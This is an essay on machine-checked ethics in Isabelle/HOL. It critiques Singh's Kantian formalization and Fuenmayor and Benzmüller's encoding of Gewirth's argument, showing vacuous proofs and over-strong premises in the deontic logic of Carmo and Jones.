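In *A Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL*, Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent used Nitpick to check that the four statements are consistent in this logic. Nitpick found a model with two worlds, one where the man goes and tells his neighbours and the actual world, where he does neither. Going is obligatory when the context contains both worlds, and not telling them is obligatory when it contains only the actual world. The two duties do not conflict because they apply in different contexts.

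### Formulas as sets of worlds

Isabelle/HOL uses higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties and functions as well as individuals, but it has no built-in notion of obligation. A *deep embedding* of another logic defines that logic's formulas as a data type and separately defines when each one is true. A *shallow embedding* writes each formula directly as an expression of higher-order logic.

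Benzmüller and colleagues used a shallow embedding. They treat a formula as a function that takes a world and returns true or false, which is another way of specifying a set of worlds. With "λw." read as "the function that takes w to", their main definitions are

- ¬A = λw. ¬(A w)
- A ∨ B = λw. (A w ∨ B w)
- □A = λw. ∀v (A v)
- O{A|B} = λw. ob B A

A formula is valid if it returns true for every world. Chisholm's third statement, O{¬t|¬g}, becomes an expression that is true when ob relates the set of worlds where the man stays at home to the set where he tells nobody. An existing prover can work on this expression without special rules for obligation. The right-hand side of the last definition doesn't depend on w, so a conditional obligation holds in every world or in none.

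Benzmüller and colleagues proved the embedding *faithful*, which means that a formula is valid in Carmo and Jones's logic exactly when the validity of its translation follows from the conditions on ob and on the two functions that describe the alternatives open to an agent. The translation therefore neither adds nor loses theorems. Their implementation was the first theorem prover for this logic. *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (2025) shows how to automate such proofs. It also conjectures that lean shallow embeddings suit certain reasoning tasks better than deep ones.

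A faithful embedding also reproduces the original logic's faults. *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (2018) embeds both standard deontic logic and Carmo and Jones's logic in Isabelle. It describes Carmo and Jones's logic as robust against cases like Chisholm's. But Kjos-Hanssen (2020), in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones*, showed that relevance, widening and persistence together have an absurd consequence. Suppose you ought to keep your promise (k), and let b be any unrelated proposition, such as "you gloat".

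1. k is obligatory in the context of all worlds.
2. By persistence, k is obligatory in the narrower context "k or not b".
3. By widening, "k or b" is obligatory in the context of all worlds.
4. By persistence, "k or b" is still obligatory given that you break your promise, since you could satisfy it by gloating.
5. By relevance, b is obligatory given that you break your promise, because in that context "k or b" amounts to b.

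So if you break your promise, you ought to gloat. The same result made the plain operator O unsuitable for conditional duties. The same argument also shows that you ought not to gloat, and the two obligations don't produce a contradiction because the logic combines obligations only when they can be met together. Nitpick's two-world model of Chisholm's case doesn't reveal the problem because only one world is left after the breach, so there is no further choice to make.

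Carmo and Jones published a revised system in 2022, but Kjos-Hanssen found a milder anomaly in it in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026). Suppose that a student whose grade is A or B ought to get an A, and a student whose grade is C or D ought to get a C. "A or C" is then obligatory in both contexts, and the revised system makes it obligatory in their union. By persistence, it stays obligatory when an A is no longer possible. The student then ought to get a C, even though a B is still possible.

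Singh's system uses the earlier conditions, so it inherits the stronger problem. The problem need not affect a verdict on a maxim that nobody has acted on yet. But the logic would be a poor guide to what Karli owes Jan after making her a false promise, which is the kind of question the logic was meant to handle.

### Singh's definitions

Singh added about 100 lines to the base logic. In her triple (C, A, G), the circumstances C and the goal G are propositions. The act A is a function that takes a person and returns a proposition, so applying "falsely promise" to Karli gives the proposition "Karli falsely promises".

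C and G therefore have no slot for the agent. If C is "Karli is short of money", the maxim becomes the law that everybody makes a false promise whenever Karli is short of money. Olson's operation replaces her name with a variable, but in Singh's system the person writing C has to avoid the problem. A natural repair would be to make C and G functions of a person as well.

Willing is defined in terms of behaviour:

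will (C, A, G) s ≡ ∀w (C → A(s)) w.

Person s wills the maxim if s does A in every world where C holds. This definition does not include the goal, although Singh describes willing as adopting a principle to live by. So if Karli makes false promises whenever she is short of money, she wills both the maxim of doing so to travel and the maxim of doing so to pay for medicine.

The goal enters with effectiveness:

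effective (C, A, G) s ≡ ∀w (will (C, A, G) s ↔ G) w.

The goal has to come about if s wills the maxim and fail to come about if s doesn't. The second half looks like a way to exclude cases where Karli would get the money anyway. However, the definition of universalizability applies effectiveness only on the supposition that everyone wills the maxim:

not_universalizable M s ≡ ∀w ((∀p will M p) → ¬effective M s).

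Under that assumption, Karli wills the maxim too, so the maxim counts as effective if G holds, regardless of what caused G. Her false promise would again count as a success if Jan paid her out of pity.

Singh also requires a maxim to be *well-formed*:

well_formed (C, A, G) s ≡ ∀w (¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A(s))) w.

The well-formedness requirement is meant to exclude maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". While using the prover, Singh discovered that Kant's formula makes the logic inconsistent if it applies to such maxims. The paper doesn't print a definition of "prohibited", but the obvious one is O{¬A(s)|C}, meaning that s ought not to do A in circumstances C. Prohibiting the breakfast maxim would then oblige you not to eat breakfast given that you are eating it, which violates the possibility condition.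 Singh counts this as a small philosophical discovery, since the literature doesn't discuss well-formedness and such a maxim could not guide anyone's action.

The formula of universal law then reads

∀M, s ((∀w well_formed M s w) → (not_universalizable M s → ∀w prohibited M s w)).

In words, if a maxim is well-formed for a person and not universalizable, that person is prohibited from acting on it. This is Korsgaard's practical reading, with "not effective" replacing "thwarts its own purpose".

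### An axiom that prohibits too much

The definition of well-formedness is much stronger than its stated purpose requires. An ordinary conditional "if C then G" is false only when C is true and G is false. Requiring both conditionals to be false in *every* world has consequences that one can derive without knowing anything about promises:

1. Suppose that a maxim (C, A, G) is well-formed for Karli. Then in every world C is true, G is false and Karli doesn't do A.
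2. Since C is true and she doesn't do A, Karli doesn't will the maxim.
3. So there is no world in which everyone wills it.
4. The statement "if everyone wills it, it is not effective" is therefore true in every world, because its first part is never true.
5. The maxim is not universalizable, and the axiom prohibits it.

As printed, the axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim, and each prohibition can be proved vacuously. If a programmer declares "when it rains, I will take an umbrella to stay dry" well-formed for Karli, the prover can show that she may not act on it. The declaration also implies that it always rains and that Karli is never dry.

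Singh presumably meant that the circumstances don't *guarantee* the act or the goal, so that C holds without G in at least one world and without A(s) in at least one world. That definition would be better, but it would not be enough, because if willing still means doing A in every world where C holds, Karli still doesn't will any maxim that is well-formed for her in the new sense. Willing would have to be evaluated separately in each world. The revised axiom would also need a new consistency check.

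The vacuous pattern already appears in Singh's results. Nitpick's countermodel to the formula in the base logic has one person and one world, where C is true and the act and the goal are false. The person doesn't will the maxim, so it counts as not universalizable, but the base logic doesn't prohibit it. The countermodel establishes that the axiom adds something to the logic, but it isn't an example of a maxim that defeats its own purpose when everyone adopts it.

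The axiom adds very little under the obvious definition of "prohibited". A well-formed maxim has circumstances that hold in every world and an act that s performs in none, so O{¬A(s)|C} means only that something true in all worlds is obligatory in the context of all worlds. The axiom excludes models with no obligations at all, which the base logic allows.

After Singh added the axiom, Nitpick found a model with one world and two people. This proves consistency, but nobody in a one-world model could have done anything else, so it is weak evidence that the axiom behaves sensibly in a realistic case. The check also doesn't cover the further assumptions about lies and belief that Singh adds for particular proofs.

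### The eight tests

Singh compared three systems: the base logic alone, her Isabelle implementation of Kroy's formula, and her own system. For most of the tests, she tried to prove or refute a sentence in each system.

| Test | What it requires | Base logic | Kroy | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger than the base logic | The formula does not already follow from the base logic | no | yes | yes |
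| Obligation universalizes across people | A maxim that is obligatory for one person is obligatory for everyone | no | yes | yes |
| Obligations never contradict | O{A} and O{¬A} are never both true | no | no | yes |
| Distributive property | O{A ∧ B} is equivalent to O{A} ∧ O{B} | no | no | yes |
| Impossible to universalize | The system prohibits acts that not everyone could do at once | no | no | yes |
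| Robust representation of maxims | The system judges maxims, not bare acts | no | no | yes |
| Conventional acts | The system can prohibit acts such as false promising | no | no | yes |
| Natural acts | The system can prohibit acts such as murder | no | no | yes |

The base logic passes none of the eight tests, Kroy's formula passes two, and Singh's system passes all of them. Singh chose the tests herself, drawing on moral intuition and the philosophical literature, and checked her formalization against them as she wrote it. She calls this test-driven development, after the programming practice of writing tests first and then code that passes them. This is a sensible way to build a system, but it makes the perfect score a weak basis for comparison. Kroy was also writing in 1976, with a different goal.

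Some results in the table were certain before anyone ran a prover. The base logic has to fail the test of being stronger than the base logic, and Kroy's formula has to fail the test about maxims because it applies to acts.

The tests for contradictory obligations and for the distributive property also measure the same thing. Singh proves that the distributive property rules out contradictory obligations, since O{A} and O{¬A} would combine into an obligation to do the impossible. The converse holds given Carmo and Jones's conditions. Widening and persistence let you weaken any obligation from A to "A or C". If two obligations A and B could not be met together, you could weaken A to "not B", which contradicts B. So if there are no contradictions, all obligations can be met together, and the combination condition joins them.

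It is unclear how Singh's axiom passes this pair. In one model with two worlds, it is obligatory that the first be actual and also that the second be actual. These obligations contradict each other, but if "prohibited" is defined as O{¬A(s)|C}, the model can still satisfy the axiom and all of Carmo and Jones's conditions. Singh's result must therefore depend on a different definition, or on a restriction to certain maxims, that the paper doesn't include. Whether a Kantian system *should* pass is also open to dispute. Wright, for one, thinks a logic of law should expose conflicting obligations.

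The most important omission is a test of whether the system permits an innocent maxim. Three of the rows test whether it can prohibit something. A system that prohibited every maxim would do well on those three, and Singh's axiom, as printed, prohibits every well-formed maxim. McCarty's case of withdrawing your savings on April 15th, or just the umbrella example, would have exposed the problem.

The tests also do not cover the contradiction in the will. The axiom checks a maxim only against its own goal, so it cannot represent ends that every rational agent must have. A system could pass all eight tests without being able to derive, on Kant's grounds, the duty to develop one's talents or to help others.

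### Changing duties and changing facts

Singh claims to meet Powers's demand for nonmonotonic reasoning on the grounds that dyadic deontic logic can retract an obligation when the context changes. This is true only in a narrow sense, even for obligations.

Suppose you have promised to meet Jan for lunch, so you ought to meet her given your promise. On the way you come across an injured man. You could still walk past him and be on time, so persistence keeps the duty to meet Jan in force in the narrower context. You can also have a duty to stay with the man, but it doesn't replace the duty to meet Jan. In this logic, that duty ends only if meeting her becomes impossible, for instance because the trains have stopped, whereas most people would say it was overridden when you came across the injured man.

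Powers was mainly concerned with facts. Unlike the default theory of Karli's promise, Singh's system cannot withdraw a prediction about lenders, because its background facts are premises in higher-order logic, which is monotonic. Her premise that nobody believes a falsehood everyone utters does not allow for even one gullible lender.

The two-place operator cannot express the missing default rule either. O{Jan believes Karli | Karli promises} means that Jan *ought* to believe Karli if Karli promises, but the machine needs a rule about whether Jan normally does. Someone writing a single example by hand can avoid defaults by choosing facts that have no exceptions in it, but Powers had in mind a machine that would keep learning facts after its programmer had finished.

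## What the machine-checked verdicts on lying and joking establish

Singh worked through three hand-written examples, and Isabelle accepted proofs that lying is prohibited, that joking is permissible, and that you may lie to a murderer who hides his intentions. Singh's undergraduate thesis presents the last two verdicts as solutions to two central controversies about Kant. The arguments come from Korsgaard's *The Right to Lie* (1986), but none of the printed proofs uses her reasons, and the two permissions appear to follow from assumptions that contradict each other.

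### Korsgaard's arguments and Singh's assumptions

Korsgaard argues that lying fails the practical test. Lies usually work by deceiving, and we believe what people tell us in a given context because most people in that context say what they think. If everyone lied there, nobody would be deceived.

Singh defines a maxim as a lie if its act requires knowingly uttering a falsehood and its goal requires that someone believe that falsehood. Singh also assumes that nobody believes a falsehood everyone utters, and calls this premise the *convention of trust*. The other assumptions are technical: the maxim has the form (C, A, G), it is well-formed for everyone, and its circumstances hold in every world.

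Korsgaard holds that jokes differ from lies because their purpose is to amuse, which they can do without deceiving anyone. Singh therefore defines a joke as a maxim of knowingly uttering a falsehood for a goal that does not require belief. Singh admits that both definitions are thin, since they leave out the liar's intent and any notion of humour. They are tolerable in a demonstration, but they would count an April Fool's trick that someone has to believe for a moment as a lie, and repeating a false rumour just to see it in print as a joke.

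In the last example, Bill comes to your door looking for Sara, whom he means to murder. She is inside, and you tell him that she is out. Korsgaard points out that a murderer who expects a useful answer must assume you don't know what he is planning. Even if everyone lied to murderers, the lie would still work, because Bill would think you take him for an ordinary caller and so would not expect you to lie.

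Korsgaard counts Bill as a deceiver even if he gives no reason for asking, because he relies on you to assume he has an innocent one. If a murderer instead announces his plan, she thinks you should refuse to answer, though you may lie if he forces an answer out of you.

Singh enters three facts for this case:

- Sara is protected only if Bill believes that she is not at home.
- *Convention of belief*: if one person believes that another is uttering a sentence falsely, the first person does not believe the sentence.
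- *Universalizability assumption*: if a maxim is universalized, and one person believes that another believes its circumstances hold, then the first person believes that the other will do the act.

### The assumptions that the proofs use

Singh calls the system explainable partly because Isabelle can list the facts used in a proof. The printed proofs show that the verdicts need only a few of the assumptions.

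| Claim | Assumptions entered | Assumptions used in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Lying is prohibited | Form of the maxim; well-formedness; definition of a lie; convention of trust; circumstances hold everywhere | Form of the maxim; well-formedness; circumstances hold everywhere |
| Joking is permissible | The same, with the definition of a joke instead of a lie | Form of the maxim; well-formedness; definition of a joke |
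| Lying to Bill is permissible | Well-formedness of Bill's maxim and of yours; the three facts about Bill and belief; a murderer is at the door in every world | Well-formedness of Bill's maxim; a murderer is at the door in every world |

The proof about lying has three steps:

1. If everyone wills the maxim, its goal fails wherever its circumstances hold.
2. So the maxim is not universalizable.
3. So, by Kant's formula, it is prohibited.

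Korsgaard's argument should establish step 1, since universal lying is supposed to defeat the liar's goal. However, the proof derives step 1 from well-formedness, without using the definition of a lie or the convention of trust. As printed, the definition of well-formedness makes the goal false in every world and implies that nobody ever does the act. So nobody wills the maxim, and step 2 holds vacuously, as it does for every well-formed maxim.

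The proof would still work if you deleted both assumptions about lying from the file, or if you replaced the lie with taking an umbrella to stay dry. Isabelle has verified that well-formed maxims are prohibited, whether or not they are labelled as lies.

The label "lie" may apply to every well-formed maxim. Singh's paper defines a lie in words, but if the file expresses "requires" with an ordinary "if … then", any such maxim meets the definition, including one about taking an umbrella. "If I do A, I utter a falsehood" is true because nobody does A, and "If G comes about, someone believes the falsehood" is true because G never comes about.

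Olson claims to capture effectiveness better than Singh did, but does not mention vacuous proofs. A reader can find the problem by comparing the paper's definitions with the assumptions listed in its proofs. If the released code defines well-formedness differently from the paper, the explanation might change, but the proof would still not use any fact about lying.

### Two permissions from contradictory assumptions

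The proof that joking is permissible does not use Kant's formula. Its three assumptions concern only the form of the maxim, its well-formedness and what a joke is, but its conclusion is about obligation.

The three assumptions should not be enough to prove that joking is permissible. In any structure where all three are true, you could change which propositions are obligatory so that joking became prohibited, and the assumptions would remain true. The changed structure would be a countermodel to the claim that joking is permissible. Since Isabelle found a proof, no structure can make all three assumptions true, so they must contradict each other.

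The contradiction probably comes from the joke's goal. If a joke can amuse people without anyone believing the story, there should be a world in which nobody believes it and the goal of amusing people is true. But well-formedness makes the goal false in every world, so no well-formed maxim can be a joke. The prover can then derive any conclusion, including that joking is permissible.

The proof that lying is prohibited also works for jokes, because it never uses the definition of a lie and the joking example includes every assumption it does use. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", as it usually does, the same file therefore proves both that the joke is prohibited and that it isn't. Singh's consistency check could not catch this because it left out the assumptions added for each example.

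Lying to Bill has the same problem. Your maxim is well-formed for you, so the vacuous argument shows that you may not act on it, while the printed proof shows that you may. That proof assumes only that Bill's maxim is well-formed and that a murderer is at the door. Unless Isabelle also applied some rule about obligation automatically, these two assumptions must contradict each other too. They would if, for instance, the file treated being at the door as Bill's act, since the well-formedness of his maxim implies that he never performs it.

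Singh noticed that this proof did not use the common-sense facts. According to a comment in the file, they are too weak to generate a prohibition against lying to a liar. That would explain why Isabelle could not prove a prohibition, but the claim it accepted was a permission, which needs its own proof.

Singh's version of Kant's formula can't be used to prove that joking is permissible, because it only prohibits maxims that fail the test. A maxim that passes might still be prohibited for some other reason. Olson's rule is an "if and only if", so in that system a maxim that passes is permissible. With Singh's formula, the appropriate result for jokes would be a countermodel from Nitpick, showing that no prohibition follows from the facts in the file.

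### What Bill can work out

The unused facts matter because the moral disagreement about this case depends on one of them. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* argues that Korsgaard's argument fails because Bill can reason that everyone talking to a murderer in search of his victim lies, and that you are talking to one, whether or not you know it, so you will lie. Bill therefore doesn't believe you, and the maxim of lying to murderers defeats its own purpose.

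To avoid this, Korsgaard needs a law that applies to people who *believe* they are talking to a murderer. Bill thinks you don't believe this, so he has no reason to expect a lie.

Singh's universalizability assumption contains Korsgaard's version, because it depends on what Bill believes that you believe. If he thinks you take him for an ordinary caller, the assumption doesn't apply, and nothing in the file implies that he sees through the lie. Suppose that a programmer changed it to "if the maxim is universalized and Bill believes that its circumstances hold, then Bill believes that you will do the act." The facts would then imply a prohibition, given suitable definitions of willing and well-formedness:

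1. Bill believes that a murderer is at the door, since he is the murderer.
2. Under the universal law, he therefore believes that you are lying when you say that Sara is out.
3. By the convention of belief, he does not believe that she is out.
4. Sara is protected only if he believes it, so she is not protected.
5. Your lie fails to achieve its goal, and Kant's formula prohibits it.

This small change reverses the result for a notorious example in Kant's ethics. It would not affect the printed proof, which doesn't use the assumption in either form.

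*Kantian Maxims and Lying* defends the plain form of the maxim with the example of a philanthropist who wants to fund good scientists but can't tell them from quacks. Stopping her from giving money to a quack would help her act on her maxim if it is to fund good scientists, but not if it is to fund people she *believes* to be good scientists.

That seems right about what she values. But when applied to Bill, the plain form produces a strange law, under which people lie even to murderers they haven't recognized. The paper accepts this on the ground that a law of nature requires only that people behave in a certain way, not that they act on a maxim. Korsgaard's version is more plausible as a law for agents, because people can respond only to a murderer they believe is there.

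Even on Korsgaard's version, the facts in the file don't show that the lie works. Singh explains in the text that Bill won't search the house if he thinks Sara is out. The proof instead assumes that if Sara is protected, Bill believes she is out. This can show that a lie fails, as in step 4. To show that a lie succeeds, the proof would need the converse, that if Bill believes Sara is out, she is protected, and a reason for Bill to believe the lie.

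A successful proof would also show less than Singh suggests, because it would apply only to Kant's formula of universal law. Korsgaard argues that this lie is permissible under that formula, but on her reading Kant's formula of humanity, the requirement never to treat people merely as means, rules out every lie, because nobody can agree to a deception without knowing about it. She concludes that Kantians need special principles for dealing with evil.

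### A repair and how to test it

The repair has two parts. First, well-formedness should require only that the circumstances guarantee neither the goal nor the act, or ◇(C ∧ ¬G) ∧ ◇(C ∧ ¬A(s)) in symbols. Second, a person should be able to will a maxim in one world and not in another. The printed proof about lying already evaluates willing at a particular world, so Singh's code may contain the second change.

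With both changes, Korsgaard's argument against lying goes through. Take any world in which everyone wills the maxim:

1. The circumstances hold there, so everyone does the act.
2. The act requires uttering a certain statement falsely, so everyone utters it falsely.
3. By the convention of trust, nobody believes it.
4. The goal requires that someone believe it, so the goal fails.
5. I will the maxim and its goal fails, so it is not effective.

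Since this holds in any such world, the maxim is not universalizable, and Kant's formula prohibits it. The argument now depends on both the definition of a lie and the convention of trust. It doesn't apply to a joke, because a joke can achieve its goal even when nobody believes the story.

The repaired system still couldn't permit the joke while prohibiting the lie if "prohibited" means O{¬A(s)|C}, the obvious definition. Suppose that Karli could tell Jan the same false story in the same circumstances, either to deceive her or to amuse her. The two maxims have different goals, but O{¬A(s)|C} doesn't include the goal, so prohibiting the lie also prohibits the joke. Singh credits the system's ability to separate lying from joking to its robust conception of a maxim, which includes a goal, but on this definition the verdict doesn't include that goal.

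Kant's formula also produces contradictory duties, because it applies to every maxim anyone could write down. One such maxim is "when it rains, I will take an umbrella in order to be the only person with one in the rain". If everyone acted on it, the goal would fail, so Karli may not take an umbrella when it rains. But she may not go without one either, because the maxim "when it rains, I will go without an umbrella in order to be the only person without one in the rain" fails for the same reason.

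A better definition would prohibit *doing A for the sake of G*, not simply doing A. Olson's operators for permission and prohibition apply to a whole maxim. Karli could then take an umbrella to stay dry, even if she may not take one in order to be the only person with one. Singh's system would need a new expression for acting on a maxim, and rules connecting it to the act and the goal.

Singh published the source code, so somebody with Isabelle could run several tests:

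- Delete the definition of a lie and the convention of trust from the example about lying. If the proof still succeeds, the verdict doesn't depend on them.
- Replace the conclusions of the joking and murderer examples with "false". If Isabelle can prove that, their assumptions are contradictory.
- Declare that taking an umbrella to stay dry is well-formed, and try to prove that it is prohibited.
- Repair the definitions and delete the convention of trust again. This time the proof about lying should fail, and Nitpick should find a world in which everyone lies and somebody still believes them.

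## Machine-checked consistency of whole ethical theories

Singh's file tests one maxim at a time. The same prover, with the same logic by Carmo and Jones, can check a complete argument for a moral principle. Like Kant, the American philosopher Alan Gewirth (1912–2004) wanted to base morality on reason alone, but he started from what anyone who acts has to accept rather than from a test for maxims. His conclusion, the Principle of Generic Consistency, is that you ought to respect other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as your own. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, encoded his argument in Isabelle/HOL, and Isabelle verified the proof.

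The claim that a machine has checked an ethical theory can mean several things:

- *The theory is consistent.* All its axioms can be true together, as Nitpick shows when it finds a model.
- *The argument is valid.* The conclusion follows from the premises, as a checked proof shows.
- *The encoding is faithful.* The formulas mean what the philosopher meant. A faithfulness proof for the underlying logic doesn't settle this, because it cannot establish that a symbol captures Gewirth's idea of goodness.
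- *The premises are true.* No prover can show this.

The argument "everyone who is short of money lies, and Karli is short of money, so Karli lies" is consistent and valid, but its first premise is false. Encoding "lies" as "says something false" would also be unfaithful, because it would count honest mistakes as lies.

### From "I act" to "I must respect everyone"

Gewirth's argument runs as follows, with the numbering simplified.

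1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. So I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them, which means that others ought at least not to interfere with them.
6. I claim this right only because I am an agent with purposes, so every such agent has it.
7. So I ought to respect everyone's freedom and well-being.

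In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth calls the right in step 5 prudential rather than moral, because the agent claims it for the sake of his own purposes. It becomes moral at step 6, where universalizability requires him to grant the same right to others.

### Why the argument needs a logic of "I"

"I have a right to my freedom" expresses one proposition when Karli says it and another when Jan does. If you replace "I" with "Karli", you lose the idea that anyone can go through the argument for themselves, and if you replace it with "everyone", you assume step 6 at the start. Necessity is also a problem. Karli might have been in a coma, so it isn't necessary that she acts, yet Gewirth thinks no agent can consistently reject the steps.

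The philosopher David Kaplan designed a logic for *indexicals*, which are words such as "I", "here" and "now". In his logic, someone utters a sentence in a *context*, which consists of a speaker, a place, a time and a world. The sentence's meaning is a function that takes a context and returns the set of worlds where what the speaker said is true. A sentence is *indexically valid* if it is true in every context at that context's own world. The usual example is "I am here now", which is true whenever anyone says it, although the speaker could have been elsewhere.

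Fuenmayor and Benzmüller kept only the speaker and the world. They represented Gewirth's kind of necessity as indexical validity, and wrote □ᴰp for "p is indexically valid". On their reading, calling freedom and well-being a "necessary good" means that they are good for me a priori, in every context, which is different from saying that I cannot do without them.

The 2026 version of *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* separates two theorems. In the weaker one, each agent can say "I have a right to my freedom and well-being". In the stronger one, each agent must accept that every agent has this right. For example, if Karli regards herself as an agent, Jan must accept that nobody ought to interfere with Karli's freedom and well-being. The stronger proof uses an ordinary variable for the agent, so it relies on Kaplan's logic mainly for □ᴰ.

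### The premises that the prover needed

Gewirth's own premises were not enough for a proof. The table shows what each step is meant to rest on.

| Step | Intended basis | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| 2. My purpose is good | Whoever acts on a purpose values it | Gewirth |
| 3. I need freedom and well-being | An axiom that states this | Gewirth |
| 4. They are necessary goods | Whoever values a purpose values what it requires; "necessary" means a priori | Gewirth, with Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's reading of "necessary" |
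| 5. I have a right to them | Necessary goods ought to be realized where possible; a person can have or lack freedom and well-being; if something ought to be so, it ought to be possible; somebody interferes with a state exactly when it is not possible | Mostly Fuenmayor and Benzmüller |
| 6. Every agent has this right | Generalization from an arbitrary agent | Ordinary logic |

The third premise for step 5 changes "ought implies can" into "ought implies *ought to* can". Gewirth wrote something close to this, namely that if I ought to do something, nobody ought to interfere with my capacity to do it.

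The premise about interference is too strong. If an earthquake makes it impossible for Karli to be well, the premise implies that somebody has interfered with her. The proof would still work with only the more plausible half, that successful interference makes a state impossible, plus the premise that somebody could interfere. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also had to assume that their version holds in every world. When they assumed only indexical validity, the tools could neither prove nor refute Gewirth's argument.

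*Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) concludes that Gewirth's argument is valid given these premises, and reports that the prover helped find and fix some "(minor) issues" in it. Nitpick confirmed that the axioms are consistent by finding a model with one person and two worlds, and a standard laptop checks the whole proof in under a second. The paper states that it does not aim to defend Gewirth's theory. Its main claim is that provers can now handle ethical theories of this complexity without oversimplifying them.

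### From "I need this" to "I have a right to it"

Critics have long objected to step 5. One question in the Pomona College course notes on Gewirth is whether someone who needs a heart transplant to live is logically committed to thinking she has a right to one. Similarly, a chess player may need her queen to win, but she doesn't think her opponent ought to leave it alone.

Gewirth argued for the step indirectly, as Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2021) explains. Suppose I deny that others ought to refrain from interfering with my freedom and well-being. Then I accept that they may interfere, and so that I may end up without them. This contradicts my earlier claim that I *must* have them.

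The reply is that "must" has changed its meaning. In step 4 it means that I cannot act without these goods, which can be true even if others are permitted to take them from me. The chess player must keep her queen in this sense too. Alasdair MacIntyre added that claiming a right, unlike needing something, presupposes a social institution that recognizes such claims. *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights* rejects his criticism, arguing that he attacked a position Gewirth did not hold.

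The formalization identifies the disputed step but doesn't justify it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller could not validate the argument without adding the premise that necessary goods ought to be realized, which they describe as representing the idea of "seeking the good". Without this premise, the other axioms have a model with two worlds in which Karli acts, values her purpose and needs freedom and well-being, yet ought to lack them. This countermodel formalizes the critics' objection.

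The notation also makes the step look easier than it is. Goodness in the file is relative to a person, since Good(a, φ) means "φ is good for a", but the obligation operator O doesn't record who has the obligation or whether it is prudential or moral. An egoist might accept that *she* ought to pursue her own well-being while denying that Jan has any reason to leave her alone. She can't express this position in the file's language, because once she accepts that her well-being ought to be realized, the remaining premises imply a duty for everyone.

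### A valid proof that proves too much

The printed proof has another problem, this time with the faithfulness of the encoding. Isabelle derives step 2 from step 1, but the proof never uses either of them again. It gets step 4 from the premise about seeking the good, which for any state φ and person a reads

◇φ → O{φ | □ᴰGood(a, φ)}.

In words, if φ is possible, then φ is obligatory given that it is a priori good for a. This sounds harmless, because it seems to apply only to things that are a priori good. But in Carmo and Jones's logic, O{A|B} implies that A and B can be true together, which has the following consequence:

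1. Take any φ that is possible. By the premise, φ is obligatory given that it is a priori good for Karli.
2. So there is a world in which φ is a priori good for Karli.
3. What is a priori does not vary between worlds, so φ is a priori good for Karli in all of them.
4. The condition of the obligation therefore holds everywhere. If φ could also have failed to be the case, φ is obligatory.

Every state that could either hold or not hold is therefore good for Karli and obligatory. This includes her having freedom and well-being, but also her lacking them. By the remaining premises, she has a right to freedom and well-being whether or not she ever acts. The axioms are still consistent, because the logic combines two obligations only when they can be met together. The proof's assumptions don't conflict and its conditions are met, so it isn't vacuous in the way Singh's were, but it doesn't follow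 Gewirth's reasoning.

A small change repairs it. The premise should apply only to a φ that is possible *and* a priori good for a:

(◇φ ∧ □ᴰGood(a, φ)) → O{φ | □ᴰGood(a, φ)}.

Step 4 now has to follow from Gewirth's premises, and it does, because the file already contains an axiom that anyone who is an agent in one context is an agent in every context. So if Karli acts, then in every context she has some purpose, values it, and therefore values the freedom and well-being it requires. This makes her freedom and well-being a priori good for her, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The repaired axioms also have a two-world model in which she ought to have freedom and well-being and it is false that she ought to lack them. With the repair, the proof follows the intended argument, but an opponent can still reject the premise about seeking the good.

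*Safety without alignment* (2023) suggests basing the safety of artificial general intelligence on Gewirth's principle, which would bind any agent that reasons well and acts for purposes, and it cites the machine-checked proof. The proposal depends on accepting Gewirth's argument, and much of it is still a research plan. A machine that reasoned from the printed axioms could conclude that people ought to have freedom and well-being and also that they ought to lack them. Even with the repaired axioms, a machine could derive the principle and still not act on it.

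### Testing logics and theories together

Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, turned this kind of work into a three-layer method called LogiKEy. On the first layer, the designer chooses a logic, embeds it in higher-order logic, tests it and proves the embedding faithful. On the second, the designer encodes an ethical or legal theory, checks that it is consistent and explores what follows from it. The third is an application, such as a component that vets a machine's proposed actions before the machine carries them out. If problems arise on a higher layer, the designer may go back and change the logic. The method is still in use, for example in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026).

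Their example from European data protection law shows why the logic might have to change. Companies must process personal data lawfully and erase data they have processed unlawfully. In the example, a contract also requires a company to keep lawfully processed data, and the company has processed Peter's data unlawfully. In standard deontic logic these statements are inconsistent, as in Chisholm's example about the neighbours. Isabelle proves that the company ought to erase the data, that it ought to keep the data, and that somebody ought to kill Mary, who has nothing to do with the case. In system E, a logic by the Swedish philosopher Lennart Åqvist, Nitpick finds a model of the rules and a countermodel to the obligation to kill Mary.

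LogiKEy's instruction to explore a theory's implications would also have helped with Gewirth. A designer who used Isabelle to test whether Karli ought to lack freedom and well-being would have found the problem, which the consistency check could not detect.

Lokhorst (2011) proposed that a robot should do some of this checking itself. He called the field computational meta-ethics, meaning automated reasoning about automated moral reasoning. Besides a list of duties, the robot would have standards for moral reasoning, which people would still have to choose. It would use provers and countermodel generators to test whether a candidate system met those standards. In one example, the robot tests Ernst Mally's 1926 axioms for obligation, which are notorious because in ordinary logic they imply that whatever ought to be the case is the case. A prover quickly derives several theorems that the standards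 exclude, so the robot rejects the combination of the axioms and the logic under test. A standard such as "not every contingent state may be obligatory" would likewise reject the printed version of Gewirth's theory.

### System E and the mere addition paradox

System E ranks possible worlds from better to worse. O{A|B} is true when A holds in all the best worlds where B holds. Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent (2019), in *Åqvist's Dyadic Deontic Logic E in HOL*, proved that their embedding of E in higher-order logic is faithful. System E avoids the absurd result about gloating over a broken promise because obligations in E need not persist in narrower contexts. The best worlds where you break your promise may be ones where you don't gloat.

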